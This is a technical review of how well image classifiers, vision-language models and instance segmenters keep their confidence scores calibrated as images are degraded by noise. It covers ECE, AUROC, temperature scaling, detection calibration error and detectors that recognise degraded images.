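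| Level | Accuracy | Older network: confidence | Older network: ECE | Newer network: confidence | Newer network: ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.74 | 0.82 | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.66 | 0.78 | 0.12 | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.54 | 0.72 | 0.18 | 0.60 | 0.06 |
| 5 | 0.40 | 0.65 | 0.25 | 0.53 | 0.13 |

The newer network is underconfident at first and becomes perfectly calibrated at level 3, where 66% of its labels are right, because its accuracy has fallen to the level of its confidence. After that it becomes overconfident, like the older network. It responds to the noise no better than the older one, since both lose 0.23 of confidence while accuracy drops by 0.46.

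The crossing point follows from two numbers. Let $u$ be the underconfidence on clean images, $k$ the confidence lost per point of accuracy, and $d$ the accuracy lost so far. Then

$$\text{confidence} - \text{accuracy} = -u + (1-k)\,d$$

which is zero when $d = u/(1-k)$. In the table that is $0.10/0.5 = 0.20$. For a rough idea of a real case, take ConvNeXt's clean ECE of 0.094 as $u$ and borrow $k = 0.6$ from ResNet-50. ConvNeXt would then stay underconfident until it had lost about 0.235 of accuracy, which would bring it down to about 63%. The borrowed $k$ may well be wrong for ConvNeXt, but the sum shows how much corruption a cautious starting point can absorb.

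Hekler and colleagues tested ImageNet-V2, a set of new photographs collected by the original ImageNet procedure. Expected calibration error (ECE) fell by 0.022 to 0.037 for the newer networks and rose by 0.016 to 0.051 for the older ones. If the newer networks were still underconfident and the older ones were already overconfident, both groups had moved towards overconfidence by similar amounts, and whether ECE rose or fell depended only on where they started.

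Hekler and colleagues report that, on ImageNet-C, the newer networks shifted less towards overconfidence than the older ones. The newer networks' confidence may have followed accuracy more closely (a higher $k$), which would be a real improvement, or they may have lost less accuracy (a smaller $d$). ECE curves alone can't distinguish between these explanations.

Testing whether confidence is lower on wrong answers requires a different measure, usually the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). This is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance. Subtracting 0.12 from every confidence would turn the older invented network into the newer one without changing AUROC.

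### Recalibration on clean images

Temperature scaling largely removes the underconfidence on clean images. Hekler and colleagues fitted the temperature on a tenth of the ImageNet validation images and left those images out of the corrupted test sets. ConvNeXt's ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.016 and ViT's from 0.038 to 0.021. Two more flexible methods, isotonic regression and spline calibration, did even better. Isotonic regression fits an increasing function from the old confidence to the new one, and spline calibration fits a smooth curve.

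For the newer networks, these gains lasted through levels 1 and 2 and then shrank sharply. Every method made EVA's calibration worse at levels 4 and 5. Temperature scaling, for example, raised EVA's ECE by 0.018 at level 4 and 0.034 at level 5 compared with the uncalibrated network.

Much of this happens because the correction raises confidence. To repair underconfidence, the fit chooses a temperature below 1. Severe corruption then pushes the network towards overconfidence, without the original underconfidence to offset it. If an engineer adds 0.10 to every confidence of the newer network in the invented table, its ECE falls to zero on clean images. But the correction already increases ECE at level 2, and it raises ECE from 0.00 to 0.10 at level 3 and from 0.13 to 0.23 at level 5.

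For an overconfident network, by contrast, fitting the temperature on clean images lowers confidence. This is still the right direction when the images deteriorate, though the reduction is probably too small. That agrees with the results on photographs outside ImageNet-C. Recalibration improved the calibration of ResNet and ViT on both ImageNet-V2 and ImageNet-A, which contains natural photographs selected because a ResNet-50 had misclassified them. It improved ConvNeXt's calibration on ImageNet-V2 but worsened it on ImageNet-A. Swin hardly responded to temperature scaling on any dataset, and the study does not establish why.

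The advantage of the flexible methods also faded. On ViT at level 5, temperature scaling gave a lower ECE than either isotonic regression or splines. A plausible reason is that a flexible curve can fit details of the clean images that no longer hold when noise is added.

Hekler and colleagues recommend ConvNeXt with temperature scaling for uses that need reliable confidence. Their figures support this for clean or mildly degraded images, but the operator of a camera that often works in the dark would first have to compare the network with and without temperature scaling on noisy images.

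### Architecture or training

Older and newer networks differ in several ways, and an experiment on skin photographs suggests that architecture is not the decisive difference. Hekler and colleagues fine-tuned ImageNet-pretrained ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT networks on about 10,000 close-up photographs of skin lesions in seven classes. They then applied 15 corruptions, including Gaussian noise and some typical of the clinic, such as black corners. ECE rose with the error rate in all four networks, including ConvNeXt, whose ECE had previously fallen. ConvNeXt still had the lowest ECE under corruption.

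They attribute the behaviour on ImageNet-C to how the networks were trained, above all to extensive pretraining on similar images. This is consistent with the results of Roschewitz and colleagues, who got their best calibration from classifiers fine-tuned from foundation models, which are large networks already trained on broad data.

Pretraining can't be the whole explanation, because the ViT in the comparison had also trained on the larger ImageNet collection and still behaved like ResNet. BEiT, EVA and ConvNeXt also differ from the ViT in regularisation and training recipe, and Hekler and colleagues did not vary these factors one at a time. So a buyer who knows only that a classifier is recent, or that it is a ConvNeXt, can't predict whether its ECE will rise or fall on another kind of image.

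### Noise compared with the average corruption

Only four of the 19 corruptions behind the ImageNet-C averages are noise: Gaussian, shot, impulse and speckle. Average ECE could therefore fall even if ECE rose under noise. For example, if ECE rose by 0.05 under each of the four noises and fell by 0.03 under each of the other 15 corruptions, the average would fall by 0.013. Hekler and colleagues plot accuracy against confidence separately for every corruption at levels 3 and 5, but they report no ECE figures for noise alone. The accompanying deposit, *Data for "Beyond Overconfidence"* (2025), lists model outputs for ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-A and the medical images but not for ImageNet-C. All six networks are publicly available, so the missing figures would not be hard to produce.

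Noise seems to reduce CLIP's accuracy more than most corruptions do. *SwordBench* reports a visible drop in accuracy from level 3 under Gaussian noise and from level 4 under shot noise, and these were the only two corruptions whose accuracy losses held across different versions of the network. *BATCLIP* (2024) reports an accuracy of 37.92% for one version of CLIP on CIFAR-10-C with Gaussian noise at level 5. Deng and colleagues report an average of 59.0% for CLIP over 15 corruptions at the same level. The two studies may have prepared CLIP differently, but that alone would not explain a gap of 21 points.

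Noise therefore probably doesn't follow the average curve. In the formula above, a corruption that lowers accuracy more at a given level moves the network further towards overconfidence, if $k$ stays the same. Under Gaussian noise, an underconfident network would then reach its crossing point at a lower level than the 19-corruption average implies, and an overconfident network would be more overconfident than the average implies. This is inferred, not measured. Noise might also have a different $k$, because it can shrink a network's features or push them towards a favoured class, and these two effects change confidence in opposite directions.

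CLIP-type models vary in calibration even before noise is added. *Toward a Holistic Evaluation of Robustness in CLIP Models* (2024) found that CLIP's reputation for good calibration without further training rested mainly on models trained on WIT, OpenAI's own collection of images and captions. CLIP models trained on other data were not consistently better calibrated than other classifiers. Fine-tuning CLIP models for a task raised their accuracy but also raised calibration error on every test set. The test sets contained new photographs, drawings and difficult natural images, but no images with added noise, so how CLIP's confidence tracks its accuracy as noise increases remains to be measured.

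### Confidence stated in words

A vision-language model takes an image and a question and generates an answer as text. If the user asks, it can also generate a confidence, such as "90%". It produces this number token by token (a token is a word or part of one), as it does the answer, rather than from a softmax over a list of labels. The number may not match the probabilities inside the network.

In *Know What You do Not Know*, Borszukovszki, de Jong and Valdenegro-Toro (2025) asked three commercial models from 2023 and 2024 (GPT-4 Vision, Gemini Pro Vision and Claude 3 Opus) to state their confidence as a percentage. They used 36 easy questions and 29 hard ones, each about a different picture, and degraded the pictures with Gaussian noise, defocus blur or JPEG compression at five levels. In one example, GPT-4 Vision correctly named the tag on a sheep's ear with 95% confidence. At noise level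 2, it answered with the same confidence that there was nothing unusual on the sheep.

On the easy questions, all three models were overconfident at every level. Accuracy fell as the images got worse while stated confidence stayed fairly stable, and the gap between them widened most visibly under Gaussian noise. Expected calibration error (ECE) barely rose under blur or compression. On the hard questions, ECE rose clearly under noise, blur and compression, so noise stood out less.

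On the easy questions, straight lines fitted to ECE against noise level had $R^2$ values of 0.88 for Claude, 0.93 for Gemini and 0.53 for GPT-4 Vision. $R^2$ measures how closely the points follow the line, not its slope. With 36 pictures, a single changed answer moves accuracy by almost three percentage points. The direction of the result is believable, but the exact slopes and the model ranking are less so.

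The models sometimes declined to answer when a picture was badly damaged. Borszukovszki and colleagues left those cases out of both accuracy and ECE, which makes a model that declines often look better. GPT-4 Vision declined far more hard questions than the other two and had the lowest ECE. The models declined more often under blur because they recognized it more readily than noise, and in some cases mistook a noisy photograph for a pointillist painting.

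The commercial models hid their internal probabilities. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, used open models to compare stated confidence with internal confidence, defined as the average probability the model had given to the tokens of its answer. The test was 100 food photographs with four possible answers each. One of the six degradations darkened the photographs and added Gaussian noise. Qwen2-VL-2B, a model with about two billion parameters, gave these results:

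| Darkness and noise | Accuracy | ECE, stated | Brier score, stated | AUROC, stated | AUROC, internal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.99 | 0.090 | 0.018 | 0.49 | 0.92 |
| Level 1 | 0.99 | 0.103 | 0.022 | 0.39 | 0.96 |
| Level 2 | 0.92 | 0.039 | 0.075 | 0.61 | 0.92 |
| Level 3 | 0.22 | 0.650 | 0.590 | 0.68 | 0.62 |

Mean stated confidence stayed between 0.87 and 0.90 in every condition, while accuracy fell from 0.99 on clean images to 0.92 at level 2 and 0.22 at level 3. From clean images to level 2, the ECE fell by more than half because accuracy dropped closer to the stated confidence, not because confidence had become a better guide to which answers were correct. The Brier score, which here compares the confidence with 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, became four times worse over the same range. At level 3, the ECE rose to 0.650.

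Temperature scaling failed here in the same way as in EVA. The temperature chosen for the clean images was $T = 0.5$, which raises a confidence of 0.90 to about 0.99. This cut the ECE from 0.090 to 0.002 on clean images but raised it from 0.039 to 0.067 at level 2 and from 0.650 to 0.756 at level 3.

Up to level 2, internal confidence separated right from wrong answers much better than stated confidence did. The clean-image AUROC is weak evidence, since an accuracy of 0.99 on 100 photographs leaves about one wrong answer to detect. At level 2 there were about eight wrong answers, and the 95% intervals did not overlap (0.43 to 0.79 for stated confidence and 0.83 to 0.99 for internal confidence). At level 3 internal confidence was no longer reliable either. It had dropped by only 0.057 from its clean value, while accuracy had dropped by 0.77. The same happened with the other model, SmolVLM,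 whose accuracy fell from 0.97 to 0.42 while its internal confidence fell only from 0.94 to 0.84. SmolVLM stated a confidence in only one of fifteen trial attempts. The experiment can't isolate the effect of noise at level 3, because that level also cut brightness to 15%.

*Bigger or Cheaper?* (2026), a study of model size and numerical precision on degraded images, favours AUROC over ECE when confidence is nearly constant. Any ECE reported for stated confidence should therefore be accompanied by the AUROC, or at least the spread of the confidence values.

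The wording of the request also affects the confidence a model reports. *How Murky Before a VLM Knows It Cannot See?* (2026) tested two newer models of similar size in fog with visibility under two metres. Qwen3-VL-2B had an accuracy of 22% and a mean confidence of 0.90 under the standard wording. Asking it to rate how likely its answer was to be correct lowered the mean to 0.73, but telling it to give a low number for unclear images raised it to 0.96. InternVL3.5-2B had an accuracy of 26%, and the three wordings gave mean confidences of 0.94, 0.99 and 0.90, in the same order. These results are for fog rather than noise, but a confidence score that changes this much with the phrasing is a poor basis for a fixed threshold on any kind of image.

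Calibration can also worsen when models report confidence on a coarser scale. *Modality Fault Lines* (2026) had models choose between low, medium and high confidence. When text, images and sound were corrupted together, the mean expected calibration error (ECE) of four models rose from 5.83 to 10.54 points, and the share of wrong answers marked "high" rose from 17.08% to 31.53%. Because all the inputs were corrupted at once, it is unknown how much the image corruption contributed.

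Training may explain some of the stubbornness. Borszukovszki and colleagues suspect that human raters reward answers that sound sure. Cui, Yang and Zhu (2026), in *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning*, point to a gap in training that rewards only correct answers: a confident mistake costs a model no more than a hesitant one. They added a penalty that compares the confidence $c_0$ stated for a clean image with the confidence $c_s$ stated for a corrupted copy of severity $s$, on a scale from 0 to 1:

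$$\ell = \max(0,\; c_s - c_0 + m + \alpha s)$$

The penalty disappears only when confidence on the corrupted copy is lower by at least $m + \alpha s$, so the required drop grows with the severity $s$. With the illustrative values $m = 0.05$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, confidence on a copy of severity 0.5 must be at least 0.15 lower than on the original. In tests on three open models with eight ImageNet-C corruptions, the penalty substantially reduced ECE and the Brier score and left accuracy largely unchanged. However, the penalty does not depend on whether the model still classifies the corrupted image correctly. A model that classifies noisy images as accurately as clean ones must still lower its confidence to avoid the penalty, even though the right size of the drop depends on how much accuracy the model loses.

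## Instance segmenters and object detectors on noisy images

A classifier labels a photograph as a whole, so it gives an answer whatever the photograph shows. An object detector locates individual objects and returns a list in which each entry has a box, a class and a score between 0 and 1. An instance segmenter adds a mask to each entry, marking the pixels inside the box that belong to the object. The list can have any length, including zero. Noise often shortens it, and a missing object has no score, so the user doesn't get a low score as a warning.

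### How Mask R-CNN produces a score

Mask R-CNN is a widely used instance segmenter that adds masks to an older object detector, Faster R-CNN. Huseljic, Herde and colleagues (2022) describe the detector in *A Review of Uncertainty Calibration in Pretrained Object Detectors*. One network scans the image and proposes about 1,000 regions that may contain an object. For each region, a second network adjusts the box and computes a softmax over the object classes and a background class.

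Suppose the object classes are cat, dog and fox, and one region contains a cat. On a clean image the logits might be 6 for cat, 2 for dog, 1 for fox and 2 for background, which gives cat a probability of 0.96. If noise weakens the evidence and the logits become 2, 1, 0.5 and 4, cat gets 0.11 and background 0.82. The network then classifies the region as containing no object, an option that most classifiers lack.

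The program then discards boxes whose most probable object class has a very low probability. It removes duplicates by non-maximum suppression, which keeps the highest-scoring box, deletes other boxes of the same class that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the next-highest box that remains. Finally, it keeps a fixed number of top-scoring boxes, usually 100.

Mask R-CNN then draws a mask for each remaining box. A third network computes the probability that each cell of a small grid, usually 28 by 28, belongs to the object. The program stretches the grid to the size of the box, and the pixels with a probability above 0.5 form the mask. Most applications then apply a score threshold, such as 0.5, and show only the detections that score above it.

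The score is the probability of the class, and it is fixed before the mask is predicted. A cat with a score of 0.96 may have a mask whose pixels all have probabilities near 0.99, or one whose pixels are near 0.55 and would fall out of the mask after a slight drop in probability. The class and mask networks use the same image features, so noise that damages one will often damage the other, but the design doesn't ensure that the score reflects the quality of the mask. Some segmenters try to correct this. YOLACT++, one of the models in Altındiş, Dalva and colleagues (2021), *Benchmarking the Robustness of Instance Segmentation Models*, adds a step that adjusts each score for the estimated quality of the mask.

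### Four failures under noise

Noise can make a segmenter fail in four ways, and a low score can give a warning in only two of them.

| Failure | What the user receives | Can a low score give a warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Missed object | Nothing | No, because there is no entry |
| Wrong class | A box and mask with a wrong label | Yes |
| Poor mask with a high score | The right label with a wrong outline | No, because the score concerns the class |
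| Invented object | An entry where there is no such object | Yes |

Altındiş and colleagues show two versions of Mask R-CNN detecting objects that were not there. One reported a pole as a tie under impulse noise, and the other reported a bottle under Gaussian noise. In an example from *Robustness Analysis on Foundational Segmentation Models* (Schiappa, Azad and colleagues, 2023), a segmenter called ODISE drew a correct mask around a person in a lightly compressed JPEG image but also labelled the person a handbag. These are single pictures chosen as illustrations, so they don't show how common each failure is.

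To count failures, a researcher needs a rule for matching predictions to objects. The usual rule uses intersection over union (IoU), the area that a predicted mask and the true mask share, divided by the area that the two cover together. If a predicted mask covers 80 pixels, the true mask covers 100, and they share 60, IoU is 60/120, or 0.5. *Differences in Detection* (Theodoridis, Schilling and Maucher, 2026) builds on TIDE, an error-analysis tool that counts a prediction as a background error if its IoU with every real object is below 0.1. TIDE counts a wrong label at an IoU above 0.5 as a class error, and a right label at an IoU between 0.1 and 0.5 as a location error. A mask with the right label and an IoU of 0.55 therefore passes as correct, although its outline may be too inaccurate for a robot that has to grasp the object.

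When a classifier abstains, its output shows that it has no answer, and a person or another sensor can then take over. A detector that misses a pedestrian on a dark, noisy road also gives no label, but it returns the same empty list as it would for an empty road at noon. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds*, point out that badly degraded images may yield few or no detections along with high confidence that no objects are present.

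When a classifier may abstain, raising its confidence threshold sends more images to a person, but raising a detector's threshold deletes more entries from its output without notifying anyone.

The deleted entries can contain useful evidence. Huseljic and colleagues show an example in which the detector DETR classified a giraffe, partly hidden by a fence, as background. The probability for background was only slightly higher than the one for giraffe. An engineer with the raw outputs could see how close the decision was, but a user who receives only the finished list could not.

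Noise may systematically bias detectors towards the background. Kang and colleagues found that classifiers' predictions drift towards the training label frequencies. Most of the regions a detector trains on are background, so the same drift would cause it to miss objects. This is a conjecture, since their experiments did not test it on detectors.

### Average precision and detection calibration error

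The standard measure of a detector or segmenter is average precision (AP). To compute it, a program sorts all predictions of one class by score, from high to low. A prediction counts as correct if its intersection over union (IoU) with a real object of that class meets a chosen threshold and no earlier prediction has been matched to that object. After each prediction, the program computes precision, the share of predictions so far that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects found so far. AP is the area under the precision-recall curve. On COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 object classes, the main figure is the mean AP over all classes and ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95.

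Average precision (AP) uses confidence scores only to rank detections, so halving every score would leave it unchanged. AP therefore doesn't measure whether 90% of detections scored 0.9 are correct.

The detection calibration error measures that. Küppers, Haselhoff and colleagues (2022), in *Confidence Calibration for Object Detection and Segmentation*, define a calibrated detector as one whose score matches its precision. They use precision because accuracy would also require a count of all the regions that the detector correctly left alone. With $n_b$ entries in score bin $b$ and $n$ entries in total, the error is

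$$\text{D-ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\big|\mathrm{prec}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\big|$$

where $\mathrm{prec}(b)$ is the precision in the bin and $\mathrm{conf}(b)$ the average score. It is the expected calibration error with precision in place of accuracy. Every term counts entries on the list, so a missed object does not affect the sum.

Suppose a segmenter processes an image of ten objects twice, once clean and once with heavy noise. For simplicity, all classes share one list.

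| Result | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Right class, good mask | 9 | 3 |
| Right class, poor mask (IoU 0.55) | 0 | 1 |
| Wrong class | 0 | 1 |
| Missed | 1 | 5 |
| Invented objects | 1 | 1 |
| Entries on the list | 10 | 6 |

On the clean image, eight of the nine correct entries have an average score of 0.95, the ninth has 0.65, and the invented object has 0.55. On the noisy image, the three good masks have scores of 0.96, 0.95 and 0.35. The poor mask has 0.94, the entry with the wrong class has 0.40, and the invented object has 0.30.

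Splitting the scores at 0.7 gives two bins. On the clean image, the upper bin has eight entries and a gap of 0.05. The lower bin has two entries, with an average score of 0.60 and a precision of 0.50, so its gap is 0.10. D-ECE is $0.8 \times 0.05 + 0.2 \times 0.10 = 0.060$. On the noisy image, the upper bin has three entries, all correct at an IoU of 0.5, so its gap is again 0.05. The lower bin also has three entries, with an average score of 0.35 and a precision of one in three, so its gap is 0.017. D-ECE is $0.5 \times 0.05 + 0.5 \times 0.017 = 0.033$.

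| Measure | Clean | Noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Precision, IoU 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Recall, IoU 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| AP, IoU 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.38 |
| AP, IoU 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.26 |
| D-ECE, IoU 0.5 | 0.060 | 0.033 |
| D-ECE, IoU 0.75 | 0.060 | 0.150 |

The calibration error has almost halved, although the model now misses half of the objects. Recall and AP reflect this loss. At an IoU threshold of 0.75, the poor mask counts as an error with a score of 0.94 and raises D-ECE to 0.150, but the five missed objects still do not affect D-ECE. If the application shows only entries with scores above 0.5, three entries remain for the noisy image, all correct at an IoU of 0.5. Precision is then perfect and D-ECE is 0.05, although seven of the ten objects are missing from the output.

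A location-aware version of the error replaces precision with the average quality of the match. *Query2Uncertainty* (Beemelmanns, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) uses it for 3D detectors, which place boxes in the space around a car. A correct box whose centre is $d$ metres from the true centre gets a quality of $1 - d/2$, so a box that is half a metre off gets 0.75. A false detection gets zero. For masks, the natural measure of quality is IoU. If every good mask in the example has an IoU of 0.85, the location-aware error rises from 0.115 on the clean image to 0.133 on the noisy one. This error takes the poor mask into account but still leaves out the missing objects.

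Reports of detection calibration error should therefore include the recall and the score threshold. According to Theodoridis and colleagues, detectors often return more than 100,000 boxes on the 5,000 COCO validation images, which contain about 37,000 annotated objects. Since each object can match only one box, at most about 37% of the boxes can be correct. The rest are mostly low-scoring boxes that an application would hide, and including or excluding them changes the calibration error. Küppers and colleagues exclude all boxes with scores below 0.3. Huseljic and colleagues recommend evaluating the raw outputs as well as the final detections, because post-processing may remove information about the network's uncertainty.

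### What noise does to average precision

The 2021 benchmark by Altındiş and colleagues is mainly of historical interest, since its models are several years old. They tested segmenters trained on clean COCO images on copies of the validation images, all corrupted at level 3. The figures are mask AP, in percent.

| Segmenter | Clean | Gaussian | Impulse | Shot | Share of AP kept under Gaussian noise |
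|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask R-CNN, ResNet-50 | 37.1 | 16.1 | 14.2 | 16.9 | 43% |
| YOLACT, ResNet-50 | 28.0 | 16.3 | 15.1 | 16.5 | 58% |
| YOLACT++, ResNet-50 | 33.7 | 22.1 | 21.2 | 22.6 | 66% |
| Mask R-CNN, Swin-S | 43.2 | 26.3 | 27.5 | 26.5 | 61% |
| Mask R-CNN, MViTV2-T | 43.8 | 26.2 | 27.2 | 26.7 | 60% |

The standard Mask R-CNN with a ResNet-50 backbone (the network that extracts the image features) lost more than half of its AP under each of the three types of noise. Brightening the images at the same level reduced its AP by only about a tenth. YOLACT kept 58% of its AP and Mask R-CNN 43%, but they ended at almost the same AP because YOLACT started lower, so the share kept can mislead. The transformer backbones, Swin-S and MViTV2-T, started with a higher AP and also kept a larger share of it.

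Replacing batch normalisation with group normalisation also raised Mask R-CNN's AP, from 16.1 to 19.7 under Gaussian noise but only from 37.1 to 38.6 on clean images. Both methods rescale the network's features, but batch normalisation, as segmenters usually apply it, uses averages from training, while group normalisation computes them from each test image. Group normalisation probably helps more under noise because noise shifts the features of all images in a similar way, and averages computed from the noisy image remove part of that shift.

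In 2023, Schiappa and colleagues tested newer segmenters under 17 corruptions at five severity levels. Their main measure, relative robustness, is the AP on corrupted images divided by the AP on clean ones. On COCO, Mask2Former had a relative robustness of 0.68 with a ResNet-50 backbone and 0.81 with Swin-L, a transformer. MaskDINO, another segmenter, had the same values with the same backbones, so the backbone seems to matter more than the parts that draw the masks. However, Mask2Former has about five times as many parameters with Swin-L as with ResNet-50, so the Swin-L version's advantage may come from its size as much as from its design.

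These values aren't comparable to the 43% for Mask R-CNN because they are averages over all levels and over corruptions as harmless as a shift or rotation of the picture, whereas the 43% is for Gaussian noise at level 3. Schiappa and colleagues found that Gaussian and impulse noise, blur, compression and snow did more damage than corruptions that leave texture intact. The most robust model on their measure, Painter, also had the lowest AP, so its robustness score can mislead in the same way as YOLACT's.

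A fall in AP from 37.1 to 16.1 could come from missed objects, wrong classes, poor masks, false detections or a mixture of these. Theodoridis and colleagues therefore compared the results object by object. They ran the same model on the clean and noisy copies of each image and matched its outputs to the real objects using AP's matching rule. They then sorted the objects into those found in both copies, only in the clean copy, only in the noisy copy, or in neither.

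Theodoridis and colleagues tested a Mask R-CNN with FAN, a backbone designed for robustness, under Gaussian noise at level 3. The noise still reduced the model's performance considerably. However, the model also detected some objects in the noisy copy that it had missed in the clean image, which they call neither intuitive nor expected.

Several ordinary causes could explain why a detector finds an object under noise that it missed in the clean image. A box with an IoU of 0.49 needs only a slight shift to reach 0.51 and count as a match. Noise may also lower the score of a neighbouring box that had suppressed the right one as a duplicate. And the matching includes low-scoring detections, so an application with a score threshold of 0.5 might never show the object. Because of these gains, the net loss can understate how many objects noise removes. A detector that finds nine objects in a clean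 image and four in the noisy copy may have lost six and gained one. The gains don't suggest that noise helps detection. The method also checks only real objects, so an engineer would still need precision to account for false detections.

AP and the number of matched objects show how much a segmenter's performance drops under noise. To learn whether its confidence scores reflect that drop, an engineer would have to record the score and mask IoU of every matched detection, as well as the number of missed objects, at each noise level. If the average IoU fell from 0.85 to 0.60 while the average score stayed at 0.9, the scores would not reflect the decline in mask quality.

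### Calibration of boxes and masks

Küppers and colleagues measured detector calibration on clean images, which gives a baseline. They fitted corrections on half of the COCO validation images and tested them on the other half. For Cityscapes, a set of German street scenes, they split the images by city. Logistic calibration, the correction in this table, passes each score through an S-shaped curve with fitted parameters.

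| Detector and images | D-ECE, IoU 0.5 | D-ECE, IoU 0.75 | After calibration, IoU 0.5 | After calibration, IoU 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, COCO | 17.8% | 29.7% | 4.4% | 4.4% |
| RetinaNet, COCO | 10.1% | 17.5% | 4.5% | 4.4% |
| Mask R-CNN boxes, Cityscapes | 10.8% | 29.5% | 3.3% | 4.4% |

A stricter IoU threshold doesn't change the scores, but it counts some previously correct boxes as errors, which raises the calibration error by 7 to 19 points. The meaning of a score of 0.9 therefore depends on how closely a box must fit, and scores corrected for an IoU of 0.5 will be overconfident for a task that needs 0.75. The correction hardly changed the area under the precision-recall curve, because its S-shaped function keeps the detections in the same order.

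To measure mask calibration, Küppers and colleagues treat every pixel in a box as a separate prediction and compare its probability with the share of pixels at that probability that belong to the object. Mask R-CNN had a pixel calibration error of 22.0% on COCO and 7.1% on Cityscapes. Histogram binning, which replaces each probability with the observed frequency in its bin, cut these errors to 6.4% and 5.7%. For pedestrians in COCO images, Mask R-CNN was overconfident at every pixel probability.

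Calibrated pixels don't guarantee good masks, because the pixels of one object tend to be wrong together. Suppose a segmenter gives each pixel of what looks like a person's arm a probability of 0.8 in each of ten images, and the region is an arm in eight of them. The pixels are perfectly calibrated, yet two of the ten masks include an arm that isn't there. Calibration and mask quality also diverged in experiments by Küppers and colleagues. When they let the correction depend on a pixel's position in the box as well as its probability, the area under the precision-recall curve for Mask R-CNN's masks on COCO rose from 0.66 to 0.76. Plain histogram binning left the area at 0.66 but gave a better Brier score, 0.150 against 0.171.

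Semantic segmentation, which gives every pixel a class without separating one object from the next, had calibration errors below 0.5% in the same study. Most of the predictions counted had low probabilities and small errors, which pull the average down. One model with an error of 0.455% had a Brier score of 0.779, which binning cut to 0.563. Küppers and colleagues' conclusion that such models need no correction therefore seems too generous. Still, separating objects probably makes uncertainty harder to estimate. Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *U-SEG*, compared semantic segmentation with panoptic segmentation, which also separates countable objects, and usually got worse results from uncertainty estimates on the panoptic task. They tested changes of dataset, not added noise.

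The corrections by Küppers and colleagues come from clean images, and so do their tests. A fixed correction applies the same curve to a noisy image as to a clean one, and Beemelmanns and colleagues give this as the reason why such corrections fail under distribution shift. They worked with two 3D detectors, one using several cameras and one using LiDAR, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses. Their remedy gives every box its own temperature, which depends on how familiar the features behind the box are from training:

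$$T_{\text{box}} = T\,\big(1 + \gamma \tanh(s\,z)\big)$$

Here $z$ measures the familiarity of the features, $s$ is a fitted scale, and $\gamma$ limits the adjustment. With illustrative values of $T = 1.5$ and $\gamma = 0.4$, the temperature can range from 0.9 to 2.1. Beemelmanns and colleagues report that the method gives better calibration than standard corrections on both ordinary and shifted data. However, it only adjusts the scores of boxes the detector has proposed, so it cannot recover objects the detector missed.

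### Detectors that recognise degraded images

When a detector misses an object, it produces no confidence score for that object that could be corrected, but the image still shows that something is wrong. Becker and colleagues therefore extend a detector with a small network that assesses the state of the whole image, whether or not the detector finds any objects.

The network learns from pairs of different photographs with the same damage, for example the same blur followed by the same noise. Training moves the outputs for each pair closer together and pushes apart the outputs for photographs with different damage, so the output comes to depend on the damage rather than the scene. A new image's degradation score is the distance, measured by angle, between its output and the average output for clean photographs. An engineer uses clean images to set the alarm threshold for a false-alarm rate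 the application can tolerate.

The test was to tell clean COCO images from copies with mixed corruptions, only one of which was noise. AUROC here measures how well a score separates the two. The comparison uses the confidence of another detector, RetinaNet, in its top three detections.

| Severity level | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degradation score (YOLOv10-m) | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.97 |
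| Detection confidence (RetinaNet) | 0.53 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

The low values for confidence at levels 1 and 2 are not necessarily a fault, because detection scores should barely change if slight damage barely affects the detections. At level 5, where detectors lose much of their AP, confidence is still a much weaker signal of damage than the degradation score. It also depends on the detector finding an object.

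With such an alarm, a car that detects no objects could respond differently depending on whether the image is degraded or clear. If the image is degraded, the car could take another picture, switch to a model for poor light or rely on other sensors. However, the alarm does not assess individual objects. Becker and colleagues stress that a detector may still be correct on a degraded image and may fail on a clear one, so the degradation score does not estimate the probability of a miss.

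A new camera may require a new threshold. Natural image degradation is also harder to recognise than artificial degradation. On real photographs of heavy snow from one driving dataset, AUROC was 0.69, and adding synthetic weather to the training data raised it only to 0.72.

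## Methods that make confidence fall with accuracy

### Why a fixed temperature fails

Temperature scaling, the correction that requires the least computation, divides the logits of every image by the same number, whether the image is clean or noisy. In the two-class model, the correct temperature rises with the noise variance, but a temperature fitted on clean images stays fixed.

Fitting the temperature on noisier images only changes the noise level at which the classifier is calibrated. In the same model, $T = 4$ gives calibrated confidence at $\sigma = 1$. Mean confidence is then 0.85 at $\sigma = 0.5$, 0.84 at $\sigma = 1$ and 0.88 at $\sigma = 2$, while accuracy is 0.98, 0.84 and 0.69, so the classifier is now underconfident at $\sigma = 0.5$ and still overconfident at $\sigma = 2$.

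In 2019, Ovadia and colleagues measured the effect in a 20-layer ResNet trained on CIFAR-10 and a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet. They applied 16 corruptions at five levels each, which gave 80 corrupted versions of each test set. The table shows the quartiles of expected calibration error (ECE) over those versions.

| Method | ImageNet, lower quartile | ImageNet, median | ImageNet, upper quartile | CIFAR-10, median | CIFAR-10, upper quartile |
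|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.057 | 0.102 | 0.164 | 0.127 | 0.288 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.031 | 0.072 | 0.129 | 0.049 | 0.180 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 0.017 | 0.043 | 0.109 | 0.034 | 0.174 |
| Ensemble of ten networks | 0.022 | 0.032 | 0.053 | 0.037 | 0.110 |

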